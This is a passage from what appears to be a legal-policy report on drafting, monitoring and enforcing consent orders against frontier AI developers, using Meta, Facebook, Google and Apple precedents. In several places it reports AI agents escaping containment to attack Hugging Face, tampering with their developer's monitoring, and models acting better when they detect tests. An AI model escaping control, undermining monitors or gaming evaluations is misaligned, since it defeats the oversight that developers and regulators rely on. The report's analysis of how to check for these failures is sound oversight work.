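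The judgment's limits also tighten if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all become subject to equivalent ones. The daily limit for teenagers then falls to one hour per app, still with a total of two hours across Meta's platforms, and the overnight block grows from six hours to nine. The rivals can become subject to such limits through a binding commitment, through legislation, or by adopting them voluntarily and having an independent auditor certify it. They must also accept similar duties to check users' ages and at least five years of outside audits.

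A new rival joins the list if it lets American teenagers create and share videos and images and competes for the same leisure time. It must also have at least five million American teenage users a month, and they must spend an average of at least 30 minutes a day on it. Products whose main function is an AI chatbot do not count. This exclusion makes the tightening easier to trigger, because chatbot companies cannot delay it, but it also means that teenagers could move from Instagram to chatbots without affecting the terms.

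The initial time limits last five years from the date Meta puts them in place or the date it is required to, whichever is earlier. The stricter limits can apply at any point in the ten years after the effective date, for as long as the rivals remain subject to theirs. The trigger depends entirely on what other companies do, so the limits would not change if Meta's own apps became more harmful to teenagers or if researchers found that two hours was too long.

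### Names, functions and capabilities

Naming the product gives a company the clearest notice and causes the fewest arguments, but names go out of date fastest. Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini in 2024, during the search case. Adding "and any successor" helps with a simple change of name, but it helps less when a developer splits a model into several smaller ones or builds it into another product, because the parties will disagree about which product is the successor.

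An order that identifies products by name also leaves out anything without a public name. An order covering "ChatGPT and its successors" would not clearly have applied to the experimental models behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

A definition by function, like the one in the Workado order, still applies if the product is renamed, but the right function is hard to choose. "Any AI model offered to the public" would leave out experimental models and internal deployment, where some of the worst failures might occur. "Any system that uses machine learning" would include spam filters, and a court might find it too broad. Functions also merge, which was the problem with Internet Explorer. Williams accepted in a footnote that function can sometimes show whether two products are the same, but only if they also meet the same demand.

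Defining coverage by risk or capability best fits the purpose of a safety order. For example, an order could apply to any model that can find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities without human help, whether the developer sells it, tests it or uses it to write code. But nobody knows whether the order covers a model until someone tests it, and the developer runs most of the tests. A developer that tests badly or late would therefore have fewer covered models than a careful competitor.

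Computing power is easier to check than a model's abilities, and California's SB 53 uses it to set its threshold. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so each year a fixed threshold will miss more models that are dangerous. Legislators can revise the threshold in a statute, but a government that wanted to lower the threshold in an order would need the developer's agreement or a new proceeding.

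An AI order could handle uncertainty about capability the way the Meta judgment handles uncertainty about age. If Meta has not assessed a new user's age within 14 days, it must treat that user as a teenager, even if the user claims to be an adult. An AI order could presume that every model above a modest computing threshold has the dangerous capability until the developer produces evidence that it does not. The developer would then have a reason to test early and well. OpenAI reasoned in much the same way about Astra's cyber capabilities. The presumption would also burden harmless models, so the threshold would have to be high enough to exclude small ones.

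### Whom an order binds

Rule 65(d)(2) limits who a federal injunction can bind to the parties, their officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and anyone else in "active concert or participation" with them. Each must have actual notice of the order. FTC administrative orders generally use similar wording.

An order against a company binds its employees only while they act for the company or help it. In *Alemite v. Staff* (1930), a federal appeals court refused to punish a man for infringing a patent in his own business, although an injunction had barred his former employer from infringing it. AI researchers often leave one developer to start another, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. An order against the old company would not bind such researchers at the new one unless it named them personally or they were using the new company to evade the order.

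Contractors are in a similar position. A cloud provider that knows about an order can be in contempt if it helps the developer run a test the order forbids, but it could run the same test on its own model without breaching the order.

A parent or sister company is not automatically a party to the order, so the government should name every entity that controls the models. California and Florida each sued more than one OpenAI entity. An order can also define the company to include any subsidiary it controls, now or later, which would keep a developer from escaping the order by moving its riskiest research into a new subsidiary.

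FTC orders usually define the company to include its "successors and assigns". They also require the company to notify the agency, typically within 14 days, of a merger, a new subsidiary involved in the covered business, or a bankruptcy filing. Twitter's privacy and security order continued to apply to X Corp. after Twitter merged into it in 2023. The AI developer xAI bought X in 2025, but the purchase didn't extend the order, which concerns users' personal information, to how xAI tests its models.

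In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB* (1945), the Supreme Court said that an order cannot bind a buyer just by mentioning "successors and assigns." Whether the buyer is bound depends on the actual relationship between the two companies. In *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973), the Court held a buyer responsible for an order to reinstate a worker with back pay because the buyer had known about the seller's unlawful conduct and had carried on the same business. A company that bought a whole AI developer, knew about its order, and kept the same staff and models would probably be responsible for the order too.

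AI deals do not always take that form. In August 2024, Google hired the founders of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and licensed its technology for a reported $2.7 billion without buying the company. A licensee in Google's position would have a good argument that it was not a successor under an ordinary successor clause. Model weights are also easy to copy. A developer could sell a copy to one company, license another copy abroad and keep the original. If it published the weights, the order would not bind anyone who downloaded them.

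Justice Department decrees often address part of this problem by requiring a company that sells its business to make the buyer accept the decree. An AI order could apply that condition to any transfer of covered weights, including a license. The developer would breach the order by handing over the weights without the recipient's written agreement to accept it, so the government would not have to prove that the recipient was a successor. The order could also require the developer to get permission before publishing the weights.

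### What happened when Character.AI failed

Character.AI, once worth more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Families had sued it over the deaths of teenagers who used its chatbots. Although Character.AI was not a frontier developer, its case shows how duties can lapse when a developer runs out of money.

Users' conversations were among the company's most valuable assets. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of those chats, TechSpot reported in November. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the bankruptcy court's approval. Character.AI said the service would continue and user data would transfer with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

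In 2025, Character.AI promised to stop users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A buyer of the company's assets would not be bound by that safety commitment merely because it took over the service. The buyer would still have to follow consumer protection law, and it could face new claims if it repeated the promise and broke it. To bind the buyer to the original promise, someone would have to write it into the purchase agreement or, in a bankruptcy sale, persuade the judge to make it a condition of the sale.

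Bankruptcy law protects personal data better than it protects safety promises. In 2000 the FTC sued Toysmart, a bankrupt online toy store that was trying to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. Congress later restricted the sale of personal information in bankruptcy when the sale would violate the company's privacy policy, and provided for an independent ombudsman to advise the judge. No equivalent rule protects a promise to test a model or secure its weights.

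A consent order would be stronger than a promise if the developer went bankrupt. Bankruptcy halts most lawsuits against a company, but a government can generally still enforce safety and consumer protection laws, so the developer would still have to obey an order to keep its weights secure. The threat of a penalty would do little to deter it, though, because the government would have to wait with other creditors to collect from whatever was left.

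Duties that cost money are also less likely than prohibitions to survive bankruptcy. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the Supreme Court treated a polluter's duty to clean up a waste site as a debt that bankruptcy could erase, because by then the state wanted only money from him. But it added that anyone in possession of the site still had to comply with environmental law. By analogy, bankruptcy could erase a developer's duty to pay an assessor, while a ban on running dangerous tests without monitoring would be more likely to survive. The developer could reduce this risk by setting aside money in advance for the assessor and for guarding the weights.

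A sale creates the largest gap in an order's coverage. Bankruptcy judges can approve sales "free and clear" of other parties' interests in the property, and courts have read that phrase broadly enough to block many claims against buyers. It is uncertain whether such a sale would free a buyer from a regulator's order on handling model weights. A government would be wise to object before the sale, as the attorneys general did, rather than test the question afterwards. It would have to move quickly, since Character.AI went from announcing its bankruptcy to completing an auction in about two months.

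### Why rivals stay free

An order binds the company that signed it or lost the case, but not its competitors. On the day it settled, Meta (2026) announced the agreement and said the protections would be "truly effective" only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too. Meta has a commercial interest in saying so, but it is partly right, because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok.

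The states tied part of Meta's payment to this complaint. Meta owes about $11.7 billion in guaranteed installments over the decade, and up to $5 billion more if its rivals accept equivalent limits and the most profitable of them also take on comparable payments. If a state's conditions are never met, Meta keeps that state's share of the extra money, according to PPC Land. The states therefore have a strong reason to pursue the other platforms. Meta's incentives are mixed because, if its rivals joined, it would pay more and face stricter limits but would no longer lose teenagers' time to less restricted apps.

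A frontier developer might accept a similar bargain. The order could set a minimum that applies at once, plus stricter duties that begin when named competitors accept the same ones. That would partly answer Anthropic's objection to binding itself alone. But a single holdout can prevent the stricter duties from taking effect, and some of the competitors are Chinese companies that American regulators could not easily bring into a settlement. The minimum should therefore include the protections that matter most.

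Federal law does provide one narrow route from an order against one company to penalties against others. Under section 5(m)(1)(B) of the FTC Act, the FTC can seek civil penalties from a company that was never part of the original case if three conditions hold:

- the FTC has found in an administrative proceeding that a practice is unfair or deceptive, and has issued a final order against it "other than a consent order"
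- the other company engages in the same practice after the order becomes final
- it does so with actual knowledge that the practice is unlawful

The FTC usually gives companies this knowledge by mailing them its past decisions. In October 2021 it sent notices about fake reviews and misleading endorsements to more than 700 companies, and each later violation could cost a recipient tens of thousands of dollars. A recipient can still defend itself in court, which must decide the facts afresh and, if either side asks, review the FTC's legal conclusion that the practice was unfair or deceptive.

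A settlement with OpenAI over false claims about containment would therefore not let the FTC seek penalties from Anthropic or Google under this provision. Nor would a judgment that California won in court, because the provision requires a decision by the FTC itself. If the FTC took a developer through its administrative process and won, it could send the decision to every other developer and seek penalties from any that knowingly made the same sort of false claim. But the fencing-in terms, such as outside testing or a duty to stop a test when monitoring fails, would still apply only to the company that lost.

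## How compliance is checked

An order does little good if the developer can break it unnoticed, so orders combine several ways of checking compliance, some of which rely much more than others on the company's own statements. By its own account, OpenAI learned of its agents' escape only from Hugging Face, so a regulator that relied on OpenAI's reports would have found out even later.

### Who does the checking

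The simplest tool is a report that the company writes. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), Facebook's current privacy order, required the company to submit a report after 180 days, sworn under penalty of perjury, explaining how it was complying with each part. The oath discourages lying but does not help with problems the company has not found.

Executive certification makes named people answerable. Every quarter, Facebook's compliance officer and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must certify that the company's privacy program complies "in all material respects" and that the company knows of no serious failure it has not corrected or disclosed. But the order lets Zuckerberg rely entirely on his own knowledge, assurances from staff and internal reports, so he can honestly sign if nobody has told him about a problem.

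An assessor reviews the company periodically from outside, while a resident monitor works inside it for months or years. After a trial over e-book prices, a judge appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich in 2013 to monitor Apple's antitrust compliance. Apple had to pay him, and it objected to his rate of $1,100 an hour and resisted his requests to interview executives. An appeals court refused to remove him, but the dispute lasted for most of his two-year term.

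A technical committee is a panel of experts that monitors a complicated remedy on the government's behalf. The government can also check compliance itself. Facebook, for example, must produce documents and appear for sworn questioning within 14 days of a written request from the FTC. FTC staff can also interview any employee who agrees. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) gives the Justice Department the same rights.

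| Tool | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker can see | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company report | Nobody; the company reports on itself | The company | Whatever the company knows | The agency |
| Executive certification | The order names the office | The company | Personal knowledge, staff assurances, internal reports | The agency |
| Outside assessment | The company, usually with agency approval | The company | Records and staff relevant to the required program | The company and the agency |
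| Resident monitor | A judge or agency | The company | Documents, staff and premises, within limits the order sets | The judge or agency |
| Technical committee | Both sides, with appointment by the court | The company | Documents, staff and source code | The government plaintiffs |
| Government inspection | The government | Taxpayers | Documents, sworn testimony, willing employees | The agency |

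### How Facebook passed its assessments

Facebook's first FTC order, from 2012, settled allegations that the company had deceived users about how widely it shared their information. Facebook denied wrongdoing. The order required an outside assessment every two years, and Facebook chose the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to do the assessments, the Daily Herald reported.

PwC's report for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". During that period, in December 2015, Facebook executives learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had misappropriated users' data. The published report is heavily redacted, and CBS News could not tell from it whether Facebook had told PwC about this.

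MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes PwC's full sentence, which helps explain the result. PwC based its opinion on the privacy program "set forth in Management's Assertion". In this kind of review, which accountants call an attestation, management describes its program and picks the criteria for judging it, and the auditor checks whether the evidence supports the description. If management leaves out a risk, the auditor may never look at it.

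The fullest critique of these reviews is *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018), which Megan Gray, a fellow at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, published soon after the scandal broke. Gray argued that an attestation can be circular, because the auditor may certify that a program is reasonable simply because management says it is. She also quotes a security expert who criticized a similar certification for letting the company design the standard it has to meet.

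Gray found the same weakness in the assessments under Google's FTC order. Google's assessor tested seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy program, employees working on it and a process for identifying risks. The public version of the first report was 22 pages long and applied the same measures to products as different as email and self-driving cars. It did not mention Google's tracking of Safari users, which took place during the period the report covered and which the FTC challenged. The assessor said it had tested each of Google's controls, but to auditors a "test" can consist of asking employees questions.

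Gray worked from redacted copies, so the full reports may have been better than they looked. She also thought that an attestation with enough detail could work much like an audit. The larger mistake was that the orders required only procedures "generally accepted in the profession", which let the companies choose an undemanding kind of review.

PwC's next report was very different. It covered 2017 to early 2019, when Congress was questioning Zuckerberg and the FTC had reopened its investigation. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC could not finish the work but wrote that it would have found Facebook's controls insufficient. Among other faults, Facebook had no properly designed process for handling misuse of data by outside parties. It seems more likely that PwC looked harder once it knew others would check its work than that Facebook's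 controls had deteriorated.

A weak assessment can also do harm, because a company can use it as a defense. Gray notes that when the FTC accused the identity-protection company LifeLock of breaching an order in 2015, one commissioner dissented partly because an outside assessor had approved LifeLock's data security. A frontier developer with a favorable report on its containment could make the same argument after a model escaped.

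### What the 2020 order changed

Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had broken the 2012 order, again without admitting them. The replacement order took effect in April 2020. Facebook still selects and pays its assessor, but the FTC, the Justice Department and a committee of independent directors must all approve the choice. Management can dismiss the assessor only if a majority of that committee agrees.

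The assessor's duties changed more. It must identify gaps and weaknesses, cite the evidence for each finding and explain why that evidence is enough. It may not base any finding primarily on what management says. Facebook must disclose every material fact to the assessor and report to both the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of confirming that an outside party has misused the data of 500 or more users. If the 2012 order had contained these terms, Facebook could not lawfully have kept Cambridge Analytica's conduct from PwC.

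The directors' committee meets the assessor at least once a quarter, partly without management. The order also required Facebook to amend its charter so that removing a committee member for doing the job in good faith takes two-thirds of the shareholder vote. Zuckerberg controlled a majority of the votes but less than two-thirds, so he could not remove a member this way alone. Several frontier developers have founders with similar power, and an order could protect their safety directors in the same way.

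The first assessment under the new order, by the consulting firm Protiviti, ran to more than 230 pages on just six months of work. MLex's *Facebook’s comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* reports that Protiviti used principles from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and said it had not relied on management's assertions. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2021) emphasized Protiviti's finding that the company had established "the key foundational elements necessary for an effective program". The letter also acknowledged "gaps and weaknesses", but most of them are hidden in the public version.

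In May 2023 the FTC proposed a stricter order, citing Protiviti's assessment and saying that the gaps together presented substantial risks to the public. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* records that Meta, formerly Facebook, called the agency's preliminary findings inaccurate or incomplete. Even so, the report required by the 2020 terms described problems, which the 2017 report had not.

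However, the FTC took almost two years to propose anything after Facebook submitted the assessment in July 2021. In that time, developers can release several generations of frontier models. One of the FTC's proposals would have shortened the delay by barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product until an assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy program had no material gaps. An AI order could contain a similar term, but the assessor would then be under great pressure to approve, since each week without approval would cost the developer money.

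### The committees at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's 2002 consent judgment, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia entered without any admission, created a committee of three software experts. The government plaintiffs chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. No one who had worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the previous year could serve. Microsoft paid all the committee's costs. The members had an office on Microsoft's campus and could interview employees, inspect documents and study the source code. They reported to the plaintiffs every six months, and immediately if they suspected a violation.

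In return, the members kept what they learned confidential and made no public statements. The government could not use their findings as evidence in court, so if the committee discovered a violation, the plaintiffs had to prove it from other sources. That rule probably made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk, but it would be a poor choice for an AI order if the only proof of a violation were the logs the committee had seen.

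The committee's most useful work was checking the technical documents that Microsoft had to supply so that competitors' server software could work with Windows. The committee's engineers tried to build working software from the documents and found many errors. Microsoft started much of the documentation over, and the judgment, which was due to end in 2007, lasted until 2011. Ordinary auditors would probably have confirmed only that the documents existed.

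The 2025 judgment against Google, which Judge Mehta imposed after trial, provides for a five-member committee to oversee the remedies. The parties nominated the first three members, whom MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026) names as Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd. Those three then picked Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor, and CJ Saretto, a technology executive, whom Mehta also approved, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*. Unless the court allows it, members may not work for Google or a competitor while serving or for a year afterwards. In Microsoft's case, the ban continued for two years after service.

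Besides having this committee monitor Google, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave it a role in deciding how to protect the privacy of search data that Google must share with rivals, and in auditing how the rivals use Google's search results. The committee can demand documents from Google. It can also hire staff at Google's expense, but only with the plaintiffs' approval and after notifying Google.

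It started slowly. Mehta appointed the first three members on January 21, 2026, but they could not begin until they had negotiated agreements on services, confidentiality and indemnity, which took until March 30. The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) describes what had happened by May 4:

- Google had sent its first draft of the agreement on access to source code and algorithms on April 14, and nobody had signed it.
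- The committee had asked on April 2 to interview a Google employee about security standards, and Google had not yet named one.
- Google had begun producing documents on its search agreements four days after the committee demanded them.
- The two sides were arguing before Mehta over whether Google and its lawyers could see confidential information that other companies gave the committee.

This is the plaintiffs' account, and some delay was expected, since Mehta had allowed one of the judgment's six years for setting up the committee. But Google had reasons to bargain over the details. Its lawyer argued for one-year terms when the government wanted three-year terms, PYMNTS reported. Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* relays reports that Google contested the members' pay and suggested that they work part-time. The parties' August status report showed that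 they still hadn't settled how to indemnify the committee's staff. It is too early to judge the committee's results, and rivals were unlikely to get any data before late 2026.

A year of preparation would be far too long for an order about AI models. The government should settle the confidentiality and access agreements before it signs the order, and attach them to it. The developer has a reason to agree quickly while it is still waiting for the case to end, but delay does it little harm once the order is signed.

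### What a checker would need to see

To verify a promise about testing or containment, a checker would need access to unreleased models, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental ones. It would also need versions without the safeguards that make a public model refuse dangerous requests, because it could not tell from a refusal whether the model was able to do what was asked.

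Test logs would record what agents did and whether anyone was watching, but they are useful only if the agents cannot interfere with them. Agents inside OpenAI did interfere with its monitoring. An order should therefore require the developer to copy logs in real time to a system that neither its agents nor the staff running the test can change.

Records of internal deployment matter because a developer's own AI agents can have access to its code, computers and next model long before the public sees those agents. The checker would need to know what permissions each model has and to sample how it uses them.

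**Incident records** must include failures the developer considers minor. An assessor working from OpenAI's public list would have missed about two-thirds of the losses of control that the company reportedly disclosed to California. Facebook's 30-day deadline for reporting an incident would also be too long for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which was over within days.

### What outside evaluators have received

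Frontier developers already let outsiders test some models, on terms the developers mostly set. METR, a nonprofit that measures dangerous AI capabilities, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning, which ordinary users can't see, and answered questions about how it trained the model. But METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing its report.

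Later that year, Anthropic asked METR to review Anthropic's analysis of whether its models might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed with the main conclusion that the risk was very low, but publicly criticized parts of the argument. This was closer to what an assessor does, because METR judged the company's reasoning as well as its model.

In January 2026, less than two weeks before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave early versions of it to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehavior in its first tests. However, the model's outputs included so many remarks about probably being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little from the results, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this and released the model on schedule.

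Each of these arrangements gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. But none gave the evaluator a continuing right to inspect logs, internal deployment or incident records, or the power to delay a release. An order could require both. The independent auditor promised in the 2026 White House accord would report to the developer's board, so it would not fill the gap.

### Why good checking is hard

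Few people are qualified to check compliance. METR and Apollo are small organizations, and many researchers who could do this work are already employed by the developers. Large accounting firms have many auditors who can trace a record or sample a log, but few who can tell whether a test has drawn out a model's full abilities. An order could have an auditing firm check the records and specialists test the models. Restrictions on past and future employment, like those for Google's committee, protect independence but would shrink the pool further, because a two-year employment ban after service would be a serious burden for an AI researcher.

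Dependence on the developer is harder to remove. METR does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission to see an unreleased model. Paid assessors also have an interest in being hired again. This dependence would matter more if the FTC adopted Villafranco and deLorimier's suggestion to let a company ask for early release from its order when an independent monitor has certified its compliance.

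Gray proposes that the FTC hire and direct the assessor while the company pays. A federal statute restricts how agencies may use money from outside their budgets, but Gray argues that it does not apply when an order makes a company spend money to prevent further violations. The FTC's 2016 order against the supplement seller Herbalife came close to Gray's proposal. Herbalife's outside auditor had to get the FTC's approval for a work plan and budget in advance, and the FTC could dismiss him. That model would suit an AI order better than the one used for Facebook, although someone at the FTC would have to understand the work plan. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, said the country had "been trying to do it on the cheap" in overseeing Facebook.

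Checking compliance could expose trade secrets, and a leak of model weights could do more damage than the violation under investigation. But an assessor can test a model on the developer's premises without holding a copy. Under Facebook's order, the assessor must give the FTC its supporting documents within 10 days of a request and may not withhold any as confidential or as trade secrets. The public sees much less, because most of the findings are withheld from the published reports. An AI order could require a public summary that states at least how many incidents occurred and whether the assessor got everything it asked for.

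The last difficulty, which has no counterpart in privacy law, is that a model may recognize a compliance test and behave better during it than in real use. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of such acts in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also recognized more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made it behave better. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

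An order that required a developer only to pass an outside test would be vulnerable to this problem. An order that required the developer to keep complete logs of real work, and let the checker choose samples without notice, would be less vulnerable, because the checker would see what the agents did when nothing in particular suggested a test. The checker could also rerun real tasks from those logs on a new model before the developer deploys it. Neither method would catch a model that behaves well until a rare opportunity arises, so the order would still need containment rules that apply regardless of the test results.

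## What happens when a company breaks an order

When a checker finds a breach, the government still has to prove it in court. It can sue for civil penalties under section 5(l) of the FTC Act or, if a judge issued the order, bring contempt proceedings. Both routes are slow. In the four best-known technology cases, the sanction came between less than a year and nine years after the conduct began.

### Civil penalties under section 5(l)

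To collect a penalty, the FTC first refers the case to the Justice Department, which has 45 days to decide whether to sue. If the department does not sue in that time, the FTC can sue on its own. The government has to show that the company more likely than not broke the order, but not that it meant to. The company can demand a jury on whether it broke the order. A judge may then set the amount of the penalty, as the Supreme Court held in *Tull v. United States* (1987), a pollution case.

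At that stage, judges consider the company's good or bad faith, the injury to the public, the company's ability to pay, the profit it made from the breach and the need to uphold the FTC's authority.

The FTC raised the maximum civil penalty to $53,088 for each violation in January 2025. It would normally have risen again in 2026, but the White House budget office told agencies to keep the 2025 levels because there was no cost-of-living adjustment, as the Federal Maritime Commission explained in the Federal Register (2026).

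Each day of a continuing failure to obey an order counts as a separate violation. In *United States v. ITT Continental Baking* (1975), a company had bought other bakeries despite a consent order forbidding it. The Supreme Court held that the violation continued for as long as the company kept them, because otherwise the company could have treated one small fine as a cost of doing business. By the same logic, a developer that released a model without a required test would probably be in breach every day until it withdrew the model or ran the test.

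### Contempt and unclear orders

The judge who issued an order usually decides, without a jury, whether the company is in civil contempt. The proof must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than the one for FTC penalties. The sanction must either compensate the victim or push the company to obey, so a fine meant to force compliance must stop when the company complies.

A fixed punishment for past disobedience is criminal contempt, which requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt and, for a serious fine, a jury. In *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the Supreme Court reviewed a Virginia judge's schedule of fines for each future breach of an injunction by a striking union. The fines had passed $64 million, and the Court ruled that such large fines under a complicated injunction were criminal. A judge who set large fines for each future breach of a detailed AI order would risk having them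 treated as criminal too. However, a developer could agree to fixed penalties in a settlement, as companies in pollution cases often do.

In *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co.* (1949), the Supreme Court considered a dispute over the meaning of an order. A lower court had ordered a paper distributor to obey the federal wage and hour law. The company adopted new pay schemes that also broke the law, and argued that the order did not mention them. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because accepting it would have let the company invent another scheme after every ruling. The Court also held that good intentions were no defense. The company could have asked the judge what the order meant, but it chose to decide for itself.

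*Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019) is more favorable to defendants. Former business associates had pursued Bradley Taggart for legal fees after a bankruptcy court discharged his debts. The Supreme Court held that a judge may not find civil contempt if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order barred the conduct. The doubt must be reasonable, so a sincere but unreasonable belief that the order allowed the conduct is ordinarily not a defense. The Court read *McComb* as a case about a persistent violator, who can fairly be made to bear the risk that an order is unclear.

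Under these rulings, a developer that breaks a vague safety term for the first time will probably avoid being held in contempt. The judge can then clarify the term, and a second breach would be much harder to excuse. This approach works well enough for wage orders, because an employer can pay the workers later.

### Google, Facebook and Twitter

All three companies were under FTC administrative orders, and all three settled the government's claims of breach without admitting them.

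The FTC's 2011 order against Google, which followed complaints about its social network Buzz, barred the company from misrepresenting how much control users had over the collection of their information. Google told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would block its advertising cookies, small files that track people across websites. According to the FTC, Google then used an exception in Safari to place the cookies anyway. Jonathan Mayer, a researcher at Stanford, exposed the practice in February 2012, and in August Google agreed to pay $22.5 million. Google pointed out that the statement came from a help page it had written in 2009, before the order. The penalty was the largest the FTC had obtained for violating an order, but it equaled only about five hours of Google's 2011 revenue.

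Facebook's 2012 order contained a similar ban and required a privacy program. The government alleged that four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a notice from its main privacy settings page. The notice had warned users that apps their friends used could collect their information, which was still true. In 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this access, but it let existing apps keep their access for another year and let some companies keep theirs for longer.

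In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue, to settle claims that it had breached an FTC order. Its share price rose when news of the deal leaked. Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it also released Facebook and its executives from claims over any other breach of the order before June 2019. A government that settled with an AI developer should avoid such a broad release, because it could cover incidents unknown outside the company.

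The order against Twitter became final in 2011 and barred it from misrepresenting how it protected the privacy of user information. From May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, and more than 140 million supplied them. Twitter also let advertisers use the information to target ads. It disclosed this itself in October 2019 and called it inadvertent. In May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million, which was about a dollar for each person who had supplied information and 3 percent of its 2021 revenue.

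### How Apple got around its injunction

In *Epic v. Apple*, a private company sued, a judge imposed an injunction after a trial, and a court found that Apple had breached it. Although the case did not involve a consent order, it is the most useful of the four for anyone planning an AI order, because Apple changed its rules and announced that it had complied while still keeping developers from doing what the injunction allowed.

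Apple takes a commission of up to 30 percent on digital goods sold in iPhone apps, and it used to forbid apps from directing customers to other ways to pay. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued in 2020. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who later signed Meta's consent judgment, rejected Epic's antitrust claims. But she found the ban on steering customers unlawful under California's Unfair Competition Law, the statute California is now using against OpenAI. Her injunction, which ran about 75 words and did not mention commissions, barred Apple from "prohibiting" developers from including "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that led to other ways to pay.

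Appeals kept the injunction on hold until January 2024. In 2023, during the hold, Apple studied two plans. The first charged no commission on outside purchases but restricted what the links could say, how they looked and where they appeared. The second dropped most of those restrictions and charged 27 percent. Apple then combined the second plan's commission with the first plan's restrictions. Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) reprints the opinion in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described Apple's planning.

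The 27 percent rate was three points below the usual 30. But Apple knew that developers would spend more than 3 percent processing the payments themselves, so an outside sale would cost them more than an ordinary one.

The restrictions made the links hard to find and unpleasant to use. Developers could not put a link on a page where customers were buying something through Apple. Apple allowed a "plain button" but required its background to match the page, which made the button invisible. Anyone who tapped a link saw a warning in large, bold type that Apple was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases on the web. Apple's staff had discussed how to make this screen "scarier". Apple had also calculated how many customers would have to abandon their purchases before developers lost more money by using links than they saved.

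The plan took effect on January 16, 2024, the day the Supreme Court declined to hear the first round of appeals. Epic went back to Gonzalez Rogers two months later. During six days of hearings that May, she became concerned that Apple was withholding information about its decision and ordered it to produce all related documents. Apple claimed many were privileged, but it withdrew or lost most of those claims. On April 30, 2025, she held Apple in contempt, banned any commission on outside purchases, and referred Apple and one of its officers for criminal investigation.

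In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding. It held that two of the link restrictions broke the injunction's literal terms, because Apple had allowed neither real buttons nor "other calls to action". In assessing Apple's commission, the court noted that "prohibit" can mean "severely hinder". It also held that a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction. But it reversed the permanent ban on commissions as punitive, because Apple could never end the ban by complying. The judge may instead ban commissions until she approves a reasonable one.

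The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to decide whether a party can be held in contempt for violating an injunction's spirit when its text does not mention the conduct. The docket for *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) sets the argument for January 11, 2027. Apple contends that four other federal appeals courts require a violation of the order's clear text for contempt. In one of its examples, a judge ruled against an Interior Department moratorium on offshore drilling, the department replaced it with a new one of the same scope, and the Fifth Circuit held that this did not violate the injunction.

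Epic denies that the appeals courts disagree, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge to Contempt Order*, and Epic Games (2026) argues that Apple violated the injunction's text in any case. Levytam (2026) reports in *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* that 32 states and the District of Columbia support Epic. Microsoft also supports Epic.

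Epic could well win on the text alone, because a fee that no sensible app developer would pay prohibits links in the ordinary sense of "prohibit". If the Court instead requires an order to specify the exact conduct it forbids, a government would have to foresee every way an AI developer might evade a safety term.

Even if courts adopted the "spirit" approach, it might not help much with consent decrees. In *United States v. Armour & Co.* (1971), a decree barred the meatpacker Armour from the grocery business, and Greyhound, which owned food businesses, bought control of Armour. The Supreme Court found no violation. It reasoned that a consent decree is a compromise between parties with opposite aims, so a judge should enforce the terms they agreed on rather than one party's purpose. An AI developer would cite *Armour*. The government's best protection is to write the purpose into the terms,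 for example by forbidding the developer to do anything that makes a required safeguard ineffective.

| Case | Term at issue | What the company did | Time from start of conduct to sanction | Sanction and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
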